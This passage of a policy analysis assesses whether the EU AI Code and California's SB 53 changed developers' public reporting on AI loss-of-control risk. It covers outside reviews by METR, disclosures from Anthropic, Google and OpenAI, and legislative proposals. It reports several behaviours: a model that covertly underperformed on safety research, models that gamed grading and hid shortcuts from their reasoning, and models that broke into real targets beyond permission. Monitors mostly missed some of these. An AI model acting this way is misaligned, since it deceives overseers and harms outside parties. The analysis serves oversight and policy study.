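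Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, Anthropic could reach the same reassuring conclusion about a more dangerous model in a future report. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have known this without METR.

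METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It relied on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

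The argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited becomes weaker as models improve. Axios reported that Anthropic wrote it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

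### Access for reviewers and evidence for readers

METR had far better access for its November work. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), Anthropic had announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff desks, company hardware and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team. The site also reported that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's analysis.

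Although METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public did not get more evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

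Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says companies' claims about loss of control are too general to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests do not prove these claims, because developers may have trained their models to do well on those tests. She would rather investigators produce new evidence than check existing safety claims. Published evidence would let competitors copy good practices, let outside scientists disagree, and expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they study.

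Cotra's argument applies to METR too, because readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR admits can be interpreted in several ways. Without that assessment, though, they would have had only Anthropic's judgement.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials of this kind of access. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

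The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic's arrangement is meant to be ongoing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators examine model alignment as well as monitoring and security, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Under their proposal, a company could redact sensitive facts but could not remove findings because it disliked them. Serious problems that a company failed to address would eventually go to a government body, a step missing from the voluntary arrangements described so far.

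### Google and OpenAI

Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit misbehavior, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These results concern the model's propensities, whereas Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only capabilities.

Google also described a training mistake in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Google used the example to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. In August, Anthropic had disclosed a related problem in which grading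 put pressure on its models' reasoning.

OpenAI published its most troubling finding about GPT-6 Astra on 4 November, two months after the model's system card, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed almost no difference.

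OpenAI linked the gap to Astra's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. The problem was that Astra did worse work without saying so. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

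OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Anthropic's Risk Report lists widespread underperformance on safety research as one of eight routes to catastrophe, and the company expects to detect it. OpenAI's finding is an example of this failure going mostly undetected by monitors, though it concerns a different model and different monitors. People discovered the behaviour by looking closely at the work.

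Later in November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's response to several incidents. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. These measures address the setting in which a model operates and would help whether it misbehaved because of a hidden goal or excessive zeal.

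### What the laws required

Anthropic had neither deployed Model 2 nor put it on the EU market, so it did not have to write a transparency report or a Model Report. It only had to send California a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using the model internally. Neither SB 53 nor the Code therefore required Anthropic to publish what the August report said about Model 2.

The incident disclosures also appear to go beyond what SB 53 requires developers to report. The incidents do not seem to fit the law's "loss of control" category, which requires physical injury. A model that attacks a real target because its testers told it the target was simulated has not clearly deceived them, either. A developer might still report such an event to the Office of Emergency Services as a precaution, but the law would not require it to tell the public.

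OpenAI's underperformance finding is a closer case. Staff first saw the behaviour in Astra's work for the company, outside any test designed to produce it, and Astra concealed what it was doing. It is debatable whether this was serious enough for SB 53's category of deceptive models. Any incident report OpenAI filed would not have been public.

| Publication | Nearest legal duty | What went beyond it | Verdict |
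|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Confidential summary of internal use for California | Public assessment of an unreleased model, and admissions about training | New argument; same eight routes as in February |
| Anthropic's assessments of the break-ins and the AISI incident | Confidential reports of incidents that meet SB 53's definitions | Public analysis of the models' behaviour | New |
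| Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments at release | Temptation tests and the training mistake | New since the 2025 card |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card | Same summary at release | Chapter on alignment | Existing kind of evidence |
| OpenAI's study of covert underperformance | Possibly a confidential incident report | Publication of rates and of the monitors' failure | New |
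| OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* | Publication of any material change to its SB 53 framework | Account of the pause | New safeguards, little on propensity |

SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk can still affect these voluntary documents. Anthropic took on some legal exposure by publishing a rating of "low" and its reasons, though the good-faith exception gives the company considerable protection.

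The Risk Report covers internal use at length, but under Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company can change more easily than its compliance framework. Calvin criticised the compliance framework for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the framework and the changes to the voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility.

### Enforcement in Europe

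Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand that a signatory fill any gaps in its account of a new model's propensities. Its enforcement powers over older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, begin a year later.

Outsiders will have trouble judging how the Office uses this power, because developers send it the full Model Reports in private. The Office could reject a weak argument about loss of control and obtain a better one without any change to the public system card. Outsiders would see a fine, but private letters might do more to improve a report.

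### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

California's regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to put in their frameworks. In August OpenAI, under criticism for the Hugging Face attack, said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one legislators passed. Neither statement commits the companies to supporting a particular amendment.

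On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations by the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations would change SB 53's basic method by having the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards. Companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

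Testing at every stage would cover models that a company never releases, such as Model 2. The recommendations would also widen incident reporting, which could then cover events that caused no injury, such as the break-ins. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

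A shutdown power would address loss of control more directly than anything in SB 53. It would only work on a model that people can still shut down, so the proposed check on companies' containment plans matters. The announcement does not specify whether the state's standards would require propensity evaluations. Independent testers could meet a general duty to test for safety by measuring only capabilities, as signatories of the Code can in some circumstances.

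These are recommendations, and most would need legislation. Two existing laws could together supply the testers that a stricter law would need. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on both.

Illinois has already gone further than California on outside checks. Its SB 315 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues explain. It also requires an annual independent audit of their compliance with the law, similar to a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. An auditor who checks compliance may find that a company ran every test it promised without judging whether the tests were any good.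 METR's complaints about Anthropic's evidence were about the quality of the testing.

### How detailed should a framework be?

New York has also adopted a framework modelled on SB 53, so how California applies its law will influence other states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should identify the important incident reports.

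The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the state ways to check what they say. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, because acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for certainty could leave the public unprotected. Some contributors to the report have since taken jobs at the regulator or at the companies it regulates, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, but they are relevant when weighing advice on how much companies should have to disclose.

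Whether anyone can enforce a framework's commitments on loss of control depends largely on how detailed they are. A company that promises to "monitor internal use for signs of misalignment" could keep that promise with a system that checks one session in a thousand. If it promises instead to check nine sessions in ten and to measure how many staged violations its monitors miss, an official can ask for the figures. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of one ambiguous phrase, and a more precise framework might have prevented it.

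Precision also has drawbacks. A detailed public description of monitoring could help a person, or a model trained on the description, evade the monitoring. Companies may promise less if breaking any promise could count as a violation. Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. By August, Anthropic's most concrete measures of capability no longer showed progress, so a framework that named them would have bound the company to tests it no longer found informative.

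California could avoid part of this problem by asking companies for detail about their evidence instead of asking for particular tests. A framework might commit a company to reporting how often its monitors miss known violations, whichever monitors it uses, and to explaining what result would change its assessment of a model. Companies could send sensitive details to the Office of Emergency Services. Such a rule would depend on the stronger evaluation ecosystem that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs, because officials would need people who can tell a demanding test from an easy one.

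## Whether the laws caused the changes

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all publishing evidence on loss of control that they had not published before July 2025. The Code and SB 53 arrived in between, but the same period also brought far more capable models, several break-ins and new outside testers. One can separate these causes by comparing each developer's documents with its own earlier ones, and by comparing developers covered by the Code or SB 53 with those covered by neither.

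### Three pairs of flagship documents

The table below pairs a flagship model document from before the final Code with one from 2026. Pages count towards propensity if they are in a chapter or section on alignment, and towards capability if they are in one on dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, hacking or AI research. OpenAI's 2026 card is a web page without page numbers, so the table uses its numbered headings instead. Results scattered among other material count as zero.

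| Developer | Documents | Propensity | Capability | Legal references in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30 pages, then 41 | 37 pages, then 34 | SB 53 and the Code, in one paragraph |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0, then 19 headings | 7 pages on AI self-improvement, then a chapter without page numbers | None in the chapters on alignment and monitoring |
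| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025), Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 0, then a section starting on page 90 | 3 pages on machine-learning research, then 34 on misuse | "Loss of Control" as a section title |

The 2025 capability figures for OpenAI and Google use page ranges listed by the Future of Life Institute, and cover only the two companies' tests of AI research.

Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that its compliance framework serves both SB 53 and the Code, but this statement appears in a subsection on its usage policy and customer support, almost 70 pages before the alignment assessment.

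Google's reporting changed the most. In November 2025, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation as its main areas of risk, with only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. Eleven months later, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had main sections on weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks specified in the Code. Google had moved machine-learning research under loss of control, so part of that section is relabelled old material. But the alignment assessment and an 11-page overall assessment of loss-of-control risk are both new compared with the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The overall assessment has a subsection on its key assumptions, similar to the explanation the Code requires of when a safety justification would fail.

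### What page counts miss

Anthropic's increase from 30 pages to 41 depends on excluding a separate 13-page chapter on reward hacking in the Opus 4 card. Reward hacking also concerns how a model tends to behave, and if those pages count, the total fell from 43 to 41. The alignment chapter shrank as a share of the card, from about 24% to 21%, because Anthropic added more than 40 pages on ordinary performance, such as coding and mathematics.

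The choice of document matters even more. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, the month the Code's duties began. It supplements the Opus 4 card and has five pages on alignment and model welfare together. A reader who compared the two as if both were full cards would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had cut its reporting by more than four-fifths just as regulation took effect.

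Developers also move evidence between documents. Anthropic now makes its full argument about misalignment in its Risk Reports and uses each system card to explain what a new model changes. The Opus 5 card covers this in about three pages, while the August Risk Report is 186 pages long.

A long chapter may also contain less about propensity than its length suggests. The GPT-6 Astra card has 17 further headings on monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. In many of the tests under these headings, OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, so the results mainly measure ability. A critic argues in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that the card compares Astra with its predecessor on metagaming in only three evaluations, two of which had very low rates of the behaviour that worried the critic.

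Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. According to a short passage in the card, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for testing and often saw the model remark that it was being evaluated.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a better standard than length. An outside reader should be able to follow a company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to take the company's judgement on trust, even if the document is candid and detailed. Checking this requires reading the argument, and two people may disagree about whether a step is missing, whereas they would get the same page count once they agreed on how to count.

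### What each cause would look like

The laws are one of at least seven plausible causes. Each should leave a different pattern in the documents.

| Cause | When reporting would change | Which developers would change |
|---|---|---|
| The Code and SB 53 | Around August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026 | Signatories and large developers covered by SB 53, especially those that had reported least |
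| More capable models | At the release of a much stronger model, whatever the date | Those with the strongest models, in any country |
| Better tests | Soon after researchers publish a new method | Any developer willing to use it |
| Incidents | Within months of the incident | The company involved, then others with similar systems |
| Outside evaluators | When evaluators gain access | Companies that let them in |
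| Competition | One or two releases after a rival's improvement | Companies that had fallen behind |
| A company's own promises | When its policy requires it | Only the company that made the promise |

Anthropic's reporting expanded most before either law took effect. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that its Opus 4 card, from May 2025, ran to about 120 pages, nearly three times as many as its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was also the first with a full alignment assessment, which Anthropic based on risks it had identified in its own research. Drafts of the Code were already public, so Anthropic may have had them in mind, but it doesn't mention them as a reason.

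Incidents are the best-documented explanation for the changes, because OpenAI says they prompted particular tests. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test with a honeypot, a planted target that the model has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI also drew on the incident when it designed tests of unwanted communication between AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a new test for Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects. All of these tests measure propensity, and neither law specifically requires any of them.

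The effects of a developer's own promises on its reporting can be hard to separate from the effects of using outside evaluators. Anthropic (2025) described its pilot sabotage report on Opus 4 as practice in producing the evidence it expected to need when a future model crossed a threshold in its voluntary policy. It also asked METR to review the report as a trial of outside accountability. Anthropic finished the report in October 2025, after the Code's duties had begun, so someone comparing only the dates could credit the Code with work that the company attributed to its own policy.

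Outside researchers published the MASK honesty benchmark in early 2025, xAI was using it by August, and Anthropic included it in the Opus 5 card. This is consistent with developers adopting new methods once they exist, though Anthropic may also have been following xAI.

The effects of competition and the law are harder to separate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, cites Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 compliance plan and OpenAI's update to its own framework in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that announcement because of SB 53. If Google borrowed from it, the law affected Google through a competitor, apart from any effect of Google's own legal duties.

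The laws' influence is clearest in the names and categories developers use. Google's list of four risks is one example, and the name of xAI's framework is another. xAI cited a "Risk Management Framework" in its August 2025 model card, but by April 2026 it was citing a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", almost exactly SB 53's name for the document the law requires. xAI did not change its division of risks into malicious use and loss of control, which was already in the earlier card.

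### Developers outside the Code

Meta refused to sign the Code, but its reporting still changed a good deal. This is evidence against the Code having caused the changes, since developers that did not sign should then have changed less. In spring 2025, Fortune reported that safety experts had criticised the model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026 Meta published a full Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model, which Samadi examines alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Code can't have required Meta to do this, but SB 53 might have, and Meta also had commercial reasons to match its competitors.

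In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no substantive tests for dangerous capabilities from DeepSeek or Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, a competitor, ran simulations on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and published the results. It also included its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The simulations tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests or pursue motives of their own. Anthropic did not include models from Alibaba or Z.ai.

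The public can learn something about Chinese models from these tests, but they don't count as a change in what Chinese developers report. They also show that the public can still get evidence when a developer reports nothing, at least where outsiders can obtain the model.

These companies are not entirely outside the regimes either, since the AI Act also applies to companies that did not sign the Code. Even among American companies, it is uncertain which ones SB 53 covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above SB 53's computing threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that in practice the law would cover only xAI and OpenAI. If CSIS is right, some of the companies that most visibly prepared for SB 53 may not have had to. But Epoch has to estimate these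 figures and could have missed some models, and Anthropic has acted as though the law applies to it.

### A difference-in-differences sum

Economists often estimate a law's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change among those the law covers and subtract the change among those it doesn't. The second change is an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

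Pages and headings cannot be averaged together, so this calculation uses the simpler measure of whether a developer's flagship document has a chapter or section devoted to propensity. The covered group is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of the three had such a section before July 2025, and all three had one in 2026. The comparison group is Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The calculation starts from the premise that none of these five had such a section in either period. For 2026 this is an assumption, and the result depends on it.

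effect = (3/3 − 1/3) − (0/5 − 0/5) = 2/3, or about 67 percentage points

This looks like a large effect, but the estimate depends heavily on how Meta is counted. If Meta's Muse Spark report counts as having a propensity section, the comparison group's share rises from zero to one in five, and the estimate falls to 47 points. But SB 53 probably covers Meta, which is a reason to put it in the first group. All four covered developers would then have had a section in 2026, compared with one of four before, and the estimate would rise to 75 points. Each Chinese developer that added a section would reduce the estimate.

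Chance could also produce the original result fairly easily. Two of the eight developers, OpenAI and Google, changed, and both were in the covered group. Of the 28 possible pairs of developers, three are entirely within the covered group. If the laws had no effect and any two developers were equally likely to change, both would be in the covered group about 11% of the time. If Meta changed as well, at least two of the three changes would fall in the covered group about 29% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance.

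Including more companies would make chance a less likely explanation, but the method would still assume that, without the laws, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is hard to believe here because the three covered developers were already ahead of the others on testing in July 2025 and might have pulled further ahead without any new law.

The yes-or-no measure also does not show Anthropic's progress. The company already had an alignment chapter in May 2025, so its score could not rise when it later added monitoring of internal use, reports from pilot users and testing by the UK AI Security Institute. A finer measure would capture these additions, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

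### Whether the laws copied existing practice

The laws could not have changed much if legislators mostly wrote down what companies already did. Anthropic has said that SB 53 formalises practices the company already followed. CSIS offers broader evidence for this view in a comparison of nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a transparency framework Anthropic had proposed to legislators. All nine require or recommend a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk.

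The history of the bills also supports this view. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan omit that requirement. New York's legislators dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models before their bill became law. The provisions that survived were mostly ones large companies could accept, although Illinois kept mandatory outside audits.

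Loss of control is an exception, because legislators had few examples to copy. Only two of the twelve company frameworks in METR's comparison named it. CSIS compared state bills and found that SB 53 was the first to include loss of control, followed by New York, Illinois and a bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta added the category after Newsom signed SB 53.

CSIS describes the process as coevolution, in which companies and governments shaped each other's rules. It doubts that the EU simply exported its approach, since a 2023 American executive order had already set out many of the principles, including a threshold based on computing power. Some people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another and co-wrote the report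 that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Largely the same companies commented on all the proposals.

A company that followed the drafting could have changed its documents months before the final text. A comparison that starts in July 2025 would count that change as existing practice and so underestimate the law's effect. CSIS compared rules with one another and did not trace when individual companies introduced particular tests, so its work cannot show how often this happened.

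### Reporting that might have shrunk

The best argument that the laws mattered is that a legal duty can stop companies from reporting less. Suppose a developer would have cut its alignment chapter from 30 pages to 10, but keeps all 30 because of a law. A before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though the law prevented a 20-page cut.

In the months before the Code, some developers published safety reports late or not at all. When Google published its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said it would publish a fuller safety report only "once per model family", according to Fortune. An AI governance expert warned that this could leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which may behave very differently from the original. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card. Anthropic,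 by contrast, published a full card with Claude 4 while Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing ones (Fortune, 2025).

SB 53 makes some of these choices harder. Its transparency reports are due at each deployment, so a large developer can't wait for the next model family, and it can't avoid reporting by declaring that a model is not at the frontier, because the law uses a computing threshold. But a model trained below that threshold needs no report, however capable it is. Companies and critics can also still disagree about whether an update needs new testing, as they did over Google's updated Deep Think in February 2026.

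Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and sets no minimum standard for a company's safety commitments. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. These are serious limits, but they apply mainly to what a company promises in its framework. The statute itself requires a report with each new frontier model, and a company cannot remove that duty by rewriting its own policy.

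Companies' behaviour since then is consistent with a law that protects some forms of reporting and not others. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, which neither SB 53 nor the Code had made permanent, while the largest developers kept publishing model documents. However, companies might have made the same choices without any law, because a pause can lose a company its place in the market and a system card is a relatively small burden.

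CSIS makes a similar argument about Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Mythos model. It writes that no authority could have compelled the company to do so, and that only a binding law can guarantee such restraint from every developer. The same reasoning applies to evidence on propensity. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to publish it, so any of the three companies could leave the alignment chapter out of its next system card and still comply with both, provided it had not promised one in its framework. The risk of a retreat is therefore a good reason to credit the laws with the continued publication of system cards, but a much weaker reason to credit them with the evidence on propensity in those cards.
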